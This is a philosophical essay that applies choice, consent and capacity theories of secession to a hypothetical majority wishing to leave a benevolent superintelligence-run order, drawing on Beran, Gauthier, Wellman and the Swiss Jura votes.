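# The right to secede by majority choice, and whether a human group could govern itself without advanced AI

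## What it would mean for a group to leave an AI-run order

Secession is a group's withdrawal of itself and its territory from an existing political order's authority to govern itself. Philosophers long neglected the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, two changes in the past few decades may explain why they took it up. Attempted and successful secessions became more common, partly because safer borders and freer trade made small states seem workable. Over roughly the same period, support grew for the idea that groups within a state have a strong case for some self-government. Under choice theories, the most permissive to come out of this work, a group may leave even a just state if a majority wants to and both the new government and the one left behind can protect people's rights.

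Choice theorists wrote about states that people run. Suppose instead that a superintelligence performs the main functions of government. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every intellectual task. This one runs the courts, hospitals and tax office well. One million of the people it governs live in a region with settled borders, and a majority of them want to govern themselves without advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across a wide range of tasks.

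We assume throughout that this AI-run order is benevolent and competent, that the million people leaving it have land where they may live, and that their leaving does not threaten the people who stay.

The assumption of benevolence removes the most familiar ground for secession, injustice. The assumption about land fills a gap that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in the major theories, which explain when a group may secede but don't fully explain why it may keep its territory. The assumption of security matters because secession can start wars. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, while Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off a murderous ethnic conflict. The encyclopedia concludes that choice theories give the wrong answer in cases like Croatia's but suit cases like Norway's, and the million are in Norway's position.

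### Secession, emigration, revolution and autonomy

Secession differs from emigration and revolution. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's 1991 account, in which people who claim a right to emigrate dispute only the state's authority to control who leaves its territory. Revolutionaries dispute the state's authority altogether, so a revolution against the superintelligence would end its rule for everybody, including people outside the region who are content with it. Secessionists want to end the government's authority over themselves and the place where they live, but are willing to let it go on governing elsewhere.

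Autonomy within a state stops short of that. The superintelligence might hand control of schools, policing and taxes to an all-human regional council. As long as it kept the final say, or could step back in when it judged that things were going badly, the region would be autonomous but not independent. Many of the million might be content with this. Philosophers who reject a general right to secede can also accept it, since their view allows for extensive self-government within a state.

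It also matters who starts the process. Malaysia expelled Singapore from its federation, so Singapore became a sovereign state without initiating the split. If the superintelligence withdrew from the region for its own reasons, the same people would govern the same territory as if they had seceded, but nobody would have exercised a right to secede.

### What kind of right the group would need

Secession would be fairly uncontroversial if the superintelligence agreed to let the region go. The difficult case is unilateral secession, where the existing government does not consent. A benevolent government might well refuse, for example because it foresaw that the region's hospitals would get worse and wanted to protect the people trying to leave.

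"The right to secede" can mean either a permission or a claim-right. A group has a permission to secede if it does no wrong by leaving, and a claim-right if others also have a duty not to interfere. If the million had only a permission, they would do nothing wrong in trying to leave, but the superintelligence might also do nothing wrong in stopping them. Choice theorists defend the claim-right, so in this case they would have to show that a government must not stop people from leaving, even though it may protect them better than they could protect themselves.

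Thought experiments are a poor guide to whether a person's intuition concerns the permission to secede or the claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes philosophers who test their theories on imaginary secessions for often leaving this unclear. The case of the million has the same problem. Someone who feels that the million should be allowed to leave has not yet decided that the superintelligence would wrong them by keeping them in.

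The claim-right is not absolute either. An absolute right would bind others whatever the consequences, and redrawing a border can lead to war and human rights abuses. The entry therefore interprets the main theorists as defending a pro tanto right, which holds unless something weightier defeats it. This label settles little until someone lists what could defeat the right, but it does put the burden on whoever wants to keep the million in to name the consideration that outweighs their claim. The obvious candidate is that human officials would protect people's rights less well than the superintelligence does.

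### Which groups have the right

Theorists disagree first over whether a group must have suffered injustice before it may secede. On a remedial-right-only theory, a group may secede unilaterally only as a last resort against serious injustice, much as people may rebel against a tyrant. In Buchanan's version, the most prominent, the injustices that count are genocide and other large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent breach of agreements to let a group govern itself within the state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The million have suffered none of these, so a remedial theorist could take their side only by arguing that rule by a superintelligence is itself an injustice. Rost (2026) gives that argument some support in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, holding that on one influential view of freedom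 even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

Primary-right theories do not require a group to have suffered injustice before it may secede. Nationalist versions give the right to groups that share certain characteristics, typically those of a nation. *Secession and Political Capacity* gives the example of the Catalans, who presumably qualify so long as both Catalonia and Spain would be viable afterwards. The million do not qualify, at least as described, because they are neighbours who share a wish but may have come from anywhere.

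Choice theories don't require a group to share a culture or ancestry. Speetzen and Wellman, in *Choice Theories of Secession*, define them as theories on which some groups may secede at their own discretion, whether or not they have ever suffered injustice. They are also known as plebiscitary theories, after the vote. A group needs majority support for leaving in its region and the ability to perform the functions of a state, and the million might have both. Of the standard theories, only choice theories could give them a right to leave without a further argument about injustice or nationhood.

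Some positions fall outside the scheme. *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession* (Weltman 2018) allows a right to secede only where secession is better from a cosmopolitan point of view, and argues that the right to political self-determination is too weak to support the other main theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another idea, based on permanent minorities. These are people who can expect their state to keep acting against their most basic values, for instance because they disagree with it about what a state is for. The description fits the million fairly well, since they may object only to the superintelligence being the one that decides, and not to any particular decision. But nobody has yet developed the idea into a full theory. The philosopher Anna Stilz, who has perhaps gone furthest with it, thinks that such minorities will mostly have a claim to more autonomy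 within the state, not to a state of their own.

### Earlier proposals for opting out of an AI's rule

Long before AI could do much, people were asking whether anyone could leave a superintelligence's government. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicted that a friendly superintelligence would choose to act as a "Sysop", a permanent protector and mediator for everyone. On a mailing list, under the subject line "Sysop vs. Liberty", Jim Fehlinger asked him whether one person could leave the Sysop for good, whether two friends could leave together, and whether everyone could agree to abandon it. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that if some catastrophe broke the arrangement, the superintelligence would give it up, and people could then leave "Sysop-free". He added that torture and child abuse might return, but that the alternative in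 that situation was extinction. His reply offered no way to leave a Sysop that was working well, which is the exit the million want.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". Under this plan, only humankind as a whole could leave. If humankind, extrapolated in this way, did not want such a system, the system would replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way.

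One questioner, Christian Rovner, was uneasy about that. Rovner wanted a minority who believed in inalienable rights to have power only "over themselves", not over everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that a collective system could later hand power to individuals, but a system that began by making each individual sovereign could never become collective. He therefore thought it more cautious to start with the collective system. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong. Under his plan, a region might still gain a right to leave if extrapolated humankind favoured one, but the million could not claim that right by holding a vote.

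A forum post, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, comes closer to their case. "Fooming" is slang for an AI's rapid improvement of itself, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The post asks anyone who starts this process to ensure that every living person can choose to move to a galaxy with a permanent ban on AGI. Each person would choose individually and would have to move, so the proposal is closer to emigration than to secession. Outsiders would have to keep out even if the inhabitants turned fascist or were about to wipe themselves out with engineered pathogens. A choice theorist could not accept that condition, because choice theories make the right to leave depend on being able to protect people. The galaxy would also still have an AI to enforce the ban, and the post predicts that this AI would have to stay more capable than the inhabitants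 forever.

A group could also stay and change the AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on city governance, defends the authority of communities to contest, revise and decommission AI systems that shape their lives. That works well enough for a system that serves one district. But if a single superintelligence also governs neighbours who are content with it, the million could not decommission it without deciding for them too.

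No AI-run order existed in December 2026, although the technology had advanced quickly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code that the big AI companies use, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Scholarship on government by AI has lagged behind, and Rost found no established literature that directly addresses even a limited governing role for a superintelligence. Applying theories of secession to the million therefore extends them to a case they do not discuss.

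### The capacity condition

The capacity condition, also called the viability proviso, requires in its simplest form that both the new and the remaining government be able to do what governments must do, above all protect basic rights. Christopher Wellman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names as the most prominent choice theorist, asks that the group be willing and able to establish a well-functioning state, and that its departure not undermine the old state's ability to function. Secession from a human-run state can seriously affect the people left behind, as when a rich region leaves a poor one. A superintelligence that governs well with the region could presumably govern well without it, so meeting the condition would depend almost entirely on whether the people who leave can govern themselves.

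To govern itself, a seceding group of a million people would need human judges, police, tax inspectors and engineers, and many of its members may never have seen a human do any of these jobs. The group might also fall further behind over time. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) worries that the people least able to make good decisions will opt out of the technologies that would improve their decisions, so that the gap keeps widening and may even produce a "dystopian underclass". The same could happen to a whole region, including children who had no vote on leaving.

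The other question is what the vote must show. A majority for leaving does not show that the voters knew what they were giving up. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so what he chose is not what he wanted. The vote count would be the same whether the voters had made this kind of mistake or had carefully decided to accept worse hospitals in order to govern themselves.

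### Four levels of doing without advanced AI

How much technology the group means to give up affects both how hard it would be to govern and what the voters would be agreeing to. There are at least four possibilities, and they would affect a hospital that needs to examine a patient's lungs in very different ways.

| Level | What the group uses | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No computers | Paper records, and machines that do no computing | Doctors read X-ray film. They have no CT scanner, because a CT scanner needs a computer to build its image. |
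| 2. Ordinary software only | Databases, payroll systems and other programs whose rules people wrote | A CT scanner produces the image and a radiologist reads it. |
| 3. Narrow AI tools | Ordinary software, plus AI systems that each do a single kind of task | A program marks suspicious spots on the image and a radiologist decides what they are. |
| 4. AI services bought from outside | Human officials and human laws, with advanced AI working under contract from across the border | An AI in the remaining order reads the image and local doctors decide whether to act on its report. |

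At level 1 the group gives up ordinary software as well as advanced AI, which is far more than it objects to. This would also make the capacity condition much harder to meet, because the new government would have to collect taxes and keep court records for a million people on paper.

Level 4 raises the opposite doubt. Humans would hold every office, but if they could neither check the advice they bought nor manage without it, the superintelligence might still govern in practice. The same tension appears in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, which considers letting the inhabitants jointly request services from AIs but warns that letting AIs do very much would be "scary", because each service would change human life in a large way.

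Levels 2 and 3 avoid both problems, but somebody has to enforce their limits. The same author asks whether people in an AGI-free world could gradually add technological parts to their own minds until the parts did most of the thinking. A narrow tool could likewise become more general with each new version. In the forum proposal, an AI would rule on such cases, but the million would have to leave them to a human court or regulator, which would need to understand the technology well enough to reject it.

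The ballot would also have to specify what level of technology the group would keep. If the wording were only "without advanced AI", a voter who wants to keep CT scanners and a voter who wants no computers at all could both vote yes.

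## The argument from consent and free association: Beran and Gauthier

A vote to leave can create a right to leave only if voters have the authority to decide which state they belong to. In "A Liberal Theory of Secession" (1984) and again in a 1998 chapter, the philosopher Harry Beran argued that they have this authority. He begins with what adults may decide for themselves and extends the argument to regions.

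### From individual consent to a regional majority

In the 1984 paper, Beran argues that adults have authority over themselves, so only their own consent can make them members of an association. Liberals already accept this about marriage and employment, and Beran thinks it holds for states too. According to Webb's *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (2006), Beran infers that states have no enforceable moral claims on their subjects except those the subjects have freely accepted, and that borders are just only when they reflect people's willingness to live together. On this view, if most people in part of a state want to leave it, the state should let them, as long as this is morally and practically possible.

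The consent has to come from people alive today, because an ancestor's decision to join a state does not bind them. But Pavlović (2022), in *Examining Normative and Applicable Aspects of the Plebiscitary Theory of Secession*, notes that people can consent passively, by not calling the state into question.

In 1998 Beran put the argument in terms of agency, and *Rethinking the Right to Secession* (Mavri 2012) sets out the steps. The state is the people's agent, not the ultimate holder of political rights, so its rights must come from the people, who can end the relationship. If a substantial part of the people no longer want the state as their agent, they may withdraw and take their territory with them. Beran had human governments in mind, but the argument extends easily to a superintelligence. The million could leave without finding any fault with its courts or hospitals, just as a client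 may dismiss a solicitor who has done nothing wrong.

Consent belongs to individuals, but Beran lets a majority decide, partly for a practical reason. States govern territory, and people who want to leave live next door to people who want to stay, so they can't each choose a state without moving. Some group has to decide for everyone in an area. Beran picks the majority because he thinks repeated majority votes on where a border should run will maximize "the number of individuals who live in mutually desired political association" (quoted by Graíño Ferrer and Kühn in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*). He also denies that a majority of the whole state can settle the matter. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result only if they accept that they belong to the group that voted, and secessionists dispute that they belong to the existing state.

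Pavlović objects that majority rule already rules out complete self-determination for individuals, so a group's right to secede can't follow from individual freedom. This seems right if "follow" means strict derivation. Someone who votes to stay and loses has no more consented to the new state than the secessionists had to the old one. Beran's argument works better as a case for making unwanted membership in a state as rare as possible. That avoids the conclusion that every dissenting individual may secede with their own house and land, which is roughly why Christopher Wellman thinks free association leads to anarchy. But on this reading, Beran accepts that some people will belong to a state without their consent.

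Consent may also be the wrong starting point. Mavri points out that hardly anyone has explicitly consented to a state, and that tacit consent is highly problematic. Webb adds that some duties don't depend on consent: parents can't end their obligations to a child by withdrawing their agreement to be parents, and a doctor must consider a patient's interests because the patient is vulnerable. If people's duties to their fellow citizens are like that, a majority vote can't cancel them.

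I think this objection seriously weakens the claim that only consent gives a state authority. It does less to weaken the more modest claim that people should be able to choose their political association when their choice places little burden on others. But the modest claim needs its own defence, since it can no longer rest on consent theory.

### Beran's exceptions

Beran did not think that every majority may leave. His 1984 paper lists circumstances that may justify a refusal. A state may have grounds to refuse if the group:

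- is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of an independent state;
- will not let groups inside its own territory secede in turn, where that is morally and practically possible;
- wants to exploit or oppress a minority that cannot secede, for example because its members live scattered across the territory;
- lives away from the state's borders, so that its departure would create an enclave;
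- occupies land that is culturally, economically or militarily essential to the existing state;
- occupies land with a disproportionately high share of the existing state's economic resources.

The exception for small groups is Beran's version of the capacity condition. It limits the right to secede, but it isn't the source of the right. On Beran's theory, a region that could run a state well has no claim to secede if nobody there wants to. A region whose people want to leave does have a claim, although it can't act on it yet if it has no judges or tax office.

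If the wish to leave already counts for something, outsiders have a reason to help a region that can't yet govern itself become capable, and Beran's 1998 conditions allow such help. A community must be able to govern itself permanently. It must also meet at least its members' basic needs, or have a reasonable prospect of doing so with development aid, provided that it won't need handouts forever. Extended to the million, these conditions suggest that the group could accept the superintelligence's help in training its first judges and doctors, as long as the help would end.

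Mavri objects that these conditions are very easy to meet, since most secessionist regions are already well organised politically, have representatives and can hold referendums. This is a fair objection for Catalonia or Scotland, but it may not apply to a region that a superintelligence has governed and where no human has run even a school district.

### Recursive secession

If a minority within a state may leave, it is hard to see why a minority within that minority may not. Beran accepts this, and his rule of recursive secession lets part of a seceding territory vote to leave the new state or stay in the old one. Pavković and Radan (2003), in *In Pursuit of Sovereignty and Self-Determination*, describe a comparison of five theories of secession in which only Beran's gives all groups an equal right to secede. The others reserve that right for nations, landowners or groups that want more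 political participation.

Recursion can also leave fewer people in a state they voted against. Suppose a region has four districts of 25,000 voters each, and everybody votes.

| District | Share voting to leave | Votes to leave | Votes to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| B | 70% | 17,500 | 7,500 |
| C | 60% | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| D | 30% | 7,500 | 17,500 |
| Whole region | 60% | 60,000 | 40,000 |

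If the whole region leaves, 60,000 people get the association they voted for. If District D stays, 70,000 do, counting the 52,500 people in A, B and C who voted to leave and the 17,500 in D who voted to stay.

The same step can be repeated. Say District C contains five wards of 5,000 voters, which voted 90, 80, 70, 40 and 20 per cent to leave. Letting the last two wards stay behind satisfies another 4,000 people, for a total of 74,000. In general, if L people in an area vote to leave and S vote to stay, a single decision satisfies the larger of the two numbers. Dividing the area in two and letting each part decide can never satisfy fewer people:

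max(L₁, S₁) + max(L₂, S₂) ≥ max(L, S)

This is because each part could always make the choice the whole area would have made, and will depart from it only if more of its own people prefer the alternative. So on this arithmetic there is no reason to stop dividing until each voter is a separate unit, when all 100,000 are satisfied and there is no state left.

Beran's exception for small groups stops this. Suppose a working state needs at least 60,000 voters to staff its courts and hospitals. Districts A, B and C have 75,000, and 65,000 after two wards of District C drop out. If two wards of District B, with another 10,000 voters, then decide to stay in the old state, the new one falls to 55,000 and can't function. Either the secession fails or the new state has to keep the two wards against their will. Beran's exception for essential land might justify keeping them, but then most people in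 those wards would be held in a state because others need them there, which is much like what the secessionists objected to.

The size exception also restricts only the wards that want to leave, which must belong to a group capable of being a state. A ward that wants to stay needs no such capacity, because the old state will go on governing it. This would matter a great deal in an AI-run order, because the superintelligence could easily take back one ward or fifty, and each one would leave the new state with fewer people to do its work.

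The minimum size is unclear, and size may not be the right thing to measure. *Secession and Political Capacity* argues that a group's ability to protect its members depends on its resources, not its numbers. Aran, a valley inside Catalonia whose roughly 10,000 people oppose Catalan independence, might manage by pooling services with other small communities, and Monaco manages on about two square kilometres because it is rich. Even a hermit in the woods might qualify, having already been to school and being entitled to refuse medical treatment. The paper is about a theory by Wellman and Andrew Altman, but the same reasoning would weaken Beran's exception if that exception is about capacity.

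Beran's 1998 chapter excludes the hermit, because it gives the right to "territorial communities", which share a habitat, consist of numerous families and can perpetuate themselves. Graíño Ferrer and Kühn call such a community a "minimum sovereignty unit" and ask how anyone could identify the last one to which the principle applies. Beran wanted small units in order to get close to individual choice, so he can't easily explain why forty families may choose but a single family may not. Someone also has to draw the first voting districts, and a vote can't settle who that should be.

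### The Jura votes

Switzerland once used a procedure very similar to Beran's. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna gave the Jura, a mostly French-speaking and Catholic region, to the mostly German-speaking and Protestant canton of Berne. After more than a century of friction, 87 per cent of Berne's voters approved a secession procedure in 1970. Mazidi and Minder describe its three rounds in *The Case of Jura in Switzerland* (2019).

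On 23 June 1974 the Jura's seven districts voted on whether to form a new canton, and 51.94 per cent were in favour. The three northern districts voted yes, while the three southern districts and German-speaking Laufen voted no. In March 1975 the southern districts voted again and chose to stay in Berne. That September, fourteen municipalities along the provisional border held their own votes. The canton of Jura came into being in 1979 without the south. Laufen, now cut off from the rest of Berne, eventually joined the canton of Basel-Land.

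We can do the same calculation for the 1974 results as for the four districts if we assume that people who voted yes wanted their own district in the new canton. Had the whole region left together, 36,802 people, or 52 per cent of those who voted, would have got what they voted for. With the northern districts leaving and the other four staying, the number rises to 49,725, or 70 per cent.

However, many separatists wanted a canton for the whole Jura, and the procedure gave them half of one. The calculation counts them as satisfied because they left Berne, although they left without some of the people they wanted to live with. They went on campaigning for reunification, sometimes violently. In 2013 the part of the Jura still in Berne voted again, and 72 per cent rejected a united canton. Siroky, Mueller and Hechter (2015), in *Cultural legacies and political preferences*, point out that people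 there preferred being a 6 per cent linguistic minority in Berne to being a 42 per cent religious minority in an enlarged Jura.

The town of Moutier disagreed with its neighbours, and in 2017 it voted to join Jura by a margin of 137 votes. A court annulled the vote in 2019, partly because people seemed to have registered as voters without living there. Moutier chose Jura again in 2021 and changed canton at the start of 2026. Repeated majority voting did give a determinate result in the Jura, as Beran claims it always does, but the result kept changing for half a century.

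The Jura case supports recursion better than it supports a claim-right to secede. Berne's voters agreed to the procedure beforehand, and the Swiss electorate approved the new canton afterwards, so nobody left unilaterally. Jura's capacity to govern itself was also much less of a problem than it would be for a new country, because Jura stayed inside Switzerland and the federal government kept performing its functions. The Swiss also limited how far division could go. In 1975 only municipalities on the provisional border could switch sides, which prevented a scatter of enclaves.

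### Gauthier's weak right

The philosopher David Gauthier also starts from free association. In *Breaking up* (1994) he contrasts his view with Buchanan's more restrictive one, which was then the only systematic philosophical theory of secession.

Gauthier defends what he calls a weak right of association. As Mavri summarises it, we may associate with people we want to associate with if they also want it, and we may leave people we don't want to associate with even if they want us to stay. The right is weak in that it gives nobody a claim to an unwilling partner. A country therefore can't appeal to its freedom of association to keep an unwilling region. The region's majority can't use that freedom to take an unwilling district along either, so Gauthier's principle seems to lead towards something like Beran's recursion.

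Gauthier adds that a group may not secede if it would make itself better off by making others worse off. This would stop a rich province from seceding to avoid paying for a poor one. *Secession and Political Capacity* agrees that fairness requires more than leaving the old state able to function, and proposes that seceders leave the remaining people as many resources per head as they take. The million would probably pass Gauthier's test, since they expect to become poorer, but they might fail the paper's stricter test if their region held unusually valuable land or minerals.

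His principle fits their case less well in another respect. The million object to the administrator, and may have nothing against their fellow citizens elsewhere. They might be glad to share a country with them if humans ran it. Beran's idea of the state as an agent that people can dismiss describes this complaint better than a right to choose one's associates does.

### Birch's criticism and Beran's reply

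The political scientist A. H. Birch answered Beran in 1984 by denying that liberal democracy implies a right to secede. He argued that a democracy respects its citizens by giving them fair procedures for influencing what the government does, and that a region that loses under those procedures has no right to leave. Birch would allow secession only if the state took in the region by force and its people have never fully consented, if the government has seriously failed to protect their basic rights and security, if the political system has failed to safeguard the region's legitimate interests, or if the government has broken a bargain meant to protect a region that others could outvote.

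Beran replied to Birch in 1988, in "More Theory of Secession", and he kept to his principle in the 1998 chapter. They disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Birch judges this by how the state treats the people in its electorate, but Beran thinks people must first accept that they belong in that electorate.

Birch's position is more convincing when a region threatens to leave because it lost a vote on taxes. The region had accepted the procedure and would have expected others to respect the result if it had won. Beran's is more convincing when people have objected to the union all along, since another fair vote among the same electorate can't address that objection.

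Birch's argument may not help a superintelligence. He was defending elected governments, and a benevolent and competent order need not be elected. If the million have no vote that could change how the superintelligence governs, it can't tell them that they had their say and lost. Birch also accepts secession when a political system fails to safeguard a region's interests, which might even support the million, although a superintelligence could reply that it safeguards those interests better than any parliament would.

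### What this would mean for the million

Beran's conditions for secession are fairly undemanding. The million need a majority and enough capacity to govern themselves and meet basic needs, and they must let dissenting districts stay behind. They don't have to show that they would govern even nearly as well as the superintelligence. Since we have assumed that their departure threatens nobody, the exception for militarily essential land is unlikely to apply.

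The exception for enclaves could be awkward, because if the superintelligence governs the whole world, any region that leaves will be surrounded by territory the superintelligence still governs. But Beran seems to have become less strict about enclaves. By 1998 he expected his principle to leave some states with independent microstates inside them, and he did not treat that as a reason to give up the principle.

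The theory offers less to people who are outvoted. Suppose that 700,000 of the million can vote and 60 per cent choose to leave. The other 280,000 adults wanted to keep the superintelligence. Those who form a majority in their own town can keep the town in the remaining order. The rest live scattered among neighbours who voted to leave, so repeating the vote in smaller areas doesn't help them. The new state must not oppress them, and they can move away if the remaining order accepts them. Pavković and Radan report that the philosopher Robert Ewin compares taking unwilling people into a new state to kidnapping them. Alan Patten has a related worry about people with loyalties to both sides.

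Beran could answer that keeping the region in the AI-run order would leave 420,000 people in an association they had rejected, which is worse than doing the same to 280,000. But comparing these numbers assumes that being outvoted harms people on both sides about equally. That may be roughly true when Jura leaves Berne and the hospitals stay much as they were. It would not be true for a patient who voted to stay and whose illness only the superintelligence can treat.

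## Wellman's argument from what governments are for

Beran bases the right to leave on consent, and only later limits it by what people need from a state. Christopher Wellman starts from that need. He argues that a state may coerce people who never agreed to it because it does necessary work that nobody else can do. This justifies holding only as much territory as the work requires, so he concludes that a state often has no good claim to a region whose people want to leave and could do the work themselves. Wellman made the argument in an article, *A Defense of Secession and Political Self-Determination* (1995), expanded it in a book, *A Theory of Secession* (2005), and returned to it with the philosopher Andrew Altman in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009).

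### Why free association is not enough

Wellman agrees with Beran and Gauthier that freedom of association includes the freedom to leave. If parents chose their children's spouses, he argues, nobody would say that the children had freedom of association just because they could divorce a spouse who mistreated them. A right to leave only an unjust state seems equally inadequate to him.

The same reasoning would let every individual withdraw, alone and at any time, which is a problem because states need contiguous territory to do their work. A court can't settle a quarrel over a fence if one of the neighbours has left its jurisdiction, and police can't do much for a street where every third house is outside their authority. Wellman concludes that unlimited freedom of association would end in anarchy.

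Supporters of free association could avoid this result if citizens had already consented to their states, perhaps by voting. Wellman replies that elections never offer voters the option of having no government. He compares the voter to a kidnapping victim who tells her kidnapper to shoot her instead of stabbing her, which doesn't mean she consents to being killed. The freedom to emigrate doesn't establish consent either. A state can tell people to obey or leave only if it already has authority over the land, so that authority did not come from their consent.

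Another hope is that hardly anyone would leave, because life without a state is so dangerous. Wellman thinks that leaving would be rational all the same. Some invented figures show why. Suppose a state has a million citizens, each of whom pays $5,000 a year in tax. The order it keeps is worth $20,000 a year to each of them when everyone contributes, and two cents less for every person who withdraws. If *n* other people stay, a citizen can expect:

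- by staying, 0.02(*n* + 1) − 5,000 dollars;
- by leaving, 0.02*n* dollars.

Leaving is better by $4,999.98 whatever the others do. But if everyone leaves, everyone gets nothing, when they could each have had $15,000.

The calculation depends on leavers still enjoying what the state provides. Someone who opts out alone still enjoys safe streets, because the state can hardly withhold them from a person who lives there. This is much less true when a whole region leaves, since a million people who left together would have to police their own streets and pay for it. The argument therefore counts heavily against scattered individuals opting out but only weakly against a region doing so, which leaves Wellman room for a right to secede.

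### The rescue that justifies coercion

If consent doesn't justify the state, something else must justify it. Morris, in a review of *A Theory of Secession*, retells the story Wellman relies on. Antonio gives a lift to a hitchhiker, Bathsheba, agreeing to take her only as far as the next town. They find that violent gangs have overrun the town, and she begs him to drive on. He never agreed to that, but he has a duty to do it because she is in great danger and he can easily get her out of it.

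Wellman thinks citizens stand to one another roughly as Antonio stands to Bathsheba. Any of them might prefer to be free of the state's coercion, but exempting people would leave others without political order, and living without it is as dangerous as the town. So nobody has a right to be exempt.

Antonio's duty has limits, though. If the town had been safe but dull, he could have left her there, even if the next one had a better hospital. This kind of argument justifies coercion only to protect people from danger. Morris doubts that it would justify even public health care or university subsidies, which most people expect a modern state to provide.

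### The three conditions

Wellman argues that existing borders can change without leading to anarchy. If states may coerce people because of the functions they perform, their borders can move whenever those functions will still be performed on both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds a majority vote in the territory to the capacity condition, which requires that the group be willing and able to run a state and that the old state still function without it. A group has a right to secede if and only if it meets all three requirements.

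By the same reasoning, Wellman finds only one plausible basis for a state's claim to its territory, which is that the state uses the territory to perform its functions. If the state can perform them without a region, and the people there can perform them for themselves, its claim to that region is open to challenge. The superintelligence would therefore have to show that it needs the million's region to govern everyone else. Having governed the region well or for a long time would not be enough.

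The encyclopedia objects that self-determination, as most philosophers and international lawyers understand it, requires only freedom from outside interference and an equal say in government. People who already have both in a legitimate state seem to have no further claim to part of its territory. The million may have a stronger claim than the Catalans, because an AI-run order might give them no say in government. But the natural remedy would be to give them a vote on how the superintelligence governs, which would not satisfy people who want humans to govern.

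The group must be willing as well as able to run a well-functioning state. Wellman examines ten objections that Abraham Lincoln raised against the secession of the American South and rejects all of them. He still thinks the Union was justified in resisting, and that his own theory explains why better than Lincoln did. One possible explanation is that the South failed the willingness requirement, because a state founded to preserve slavery was not willing to protect the rights of everyone in it, however competent its officials were.

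Wellman also requires that neither the process of redrawing a border nor its result interrupt the benefits that states provide. A new government that would run good courts only after two years of chaos therefore doesn't qualify. A region that has never had a human judge would probably need a gradual handover, with the superintelligence running each service until people can take it over.

An existing state could abuse the ability requirement by preventing a group from becoming able to govern itself. According to *Secession and Political Capacity*, Altman and Wellman deny that a colonial power can defeat a colony's right by withholding the resources the colony needs to show that it can govern. The same principle would bar a superintelligence from refusing to let anyone in a region train as a judge and then denying the region's right to secede because it has no judges. The case is less clear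 if the superintelligence withheld nothing and people never learned because they had no reason to.

### Which functions, and how vague the list is

In his 2005 book, Wellman requires that both states be able to perform "the requisite political functions". He gives securing a just peace as an example but doesn't provide a full list. Later readings and the 2009 book specify these functions differently, and would set quite different requirements for the million.

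| Source | What a state must do | What the million would have to run |
|---|---|---|
| Wellman's own example | Secure a just peace | Police, courts and some form of defence |
| The encyclopedia's reading of Wellman | Secure basic rights and justice, keep order and provide essential infrastructure | All of the above, plus water, power and roads |
| Altman and Wellman | Protect the rights in Articles 3–20, 25 and 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Police and courts, plus schools, medical care and support for people who can't provide for themselves |

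The third version is the most precise. Articles 3 to 20 cover such things as life, liberty, fair trials, property and free expression, Article 25 covers an adequate standard of living, including medical care, and Article 26 covers education. According to *Secession and Political Capacity*, Altman and Wellman treat the list as a proxy for what really matters, people having "sufficient prospects for a decent life". This makes the standard somewhat vague again, because a village school and a great university both provide education and the list doesn't specify which is enough. Morris made the same complaint about the earlier book, arguing that we can't tell which groups may leave until we know which functions count and at what level states must perform them.

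The longer list also fits poorly with the story of Antonio and Bathsheba. If states may coerce people only to save others from danger, they have fairly few functions. A new state that must also provide schools and clinics would need taxes that the story doesn't obviously allow. Wellman could say that a life without any schooling or medicine is itself dangerous, which is plausible for basic services but much less so for advanced ones.

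Altman and Wellman leave out Article 21, on taking part in government, because they deny that democracy is a human right. Their account therefore seems to allow an unelected superintelligence to run a legitimate state. Other writers on AI are more suspicious. Rost applies a scheme that divides AI governance into four types, and puts a superintelligence's authority in the type that the scheme's author finds most troubling, where decisions bind people without any democratic process. The million don't have to settle this dispute, since Wellman allows secession from legitimate states too.

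### Why self-determination has weight of its own

So far the argument shows only that moving a border may do no harm, not that a state must let a region go. To show that a state must, Wellman needs self-determination to have value apart from its results. He openly assumes that people should, other things being equal, be free to direct their own lives, and accepts that his argument won't persuade anyone who disagrees. But he does argue that groups, as well as individuals, have a claim to govern themselves.

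His evidence comes from cases in which outsiders take over without doing any damage. Taylor's *Territorial Jurisdiction* discusses an example from Anna Stilz. The Allies justly occupied Germany in 1945. Suppose the United States had then annexed its zone as a new American state instead of giving it back, protected everyone's human rights and let the Germans vote. Most people think this would have been wrong, even if it left no individual German worse off. Wellman says much the same about colonial rule that exploits nobody and even improves people's lives.

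According to Morris, Wellman considers three explanations of why we should respect a group's autonomy: that groups matter in themselves, that individual autonomy requires it, or that it makes individuals better off. Wellman rejects all three and concludes that we owe the duty to respect a group's autonomy to the group as a whole, and that this duty can bind us even when breaking it would be better for everyone. He argues that if we deny this, we cannot explain why a just state's sovereignty deserves respect, why benign colonial rule is wrong, or why people have a right to democracy even when another system would get better results.

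Webb finds this unsatisfying and asks what makes benign colonial rule seem wrong. If it seems wrong because it violates self-determination, Wellman has assumed the principle he set out to defend. If it seems wrong for no further reason, the importance of self-determination depends entirely on people's intuitions and could diminish if they changed.

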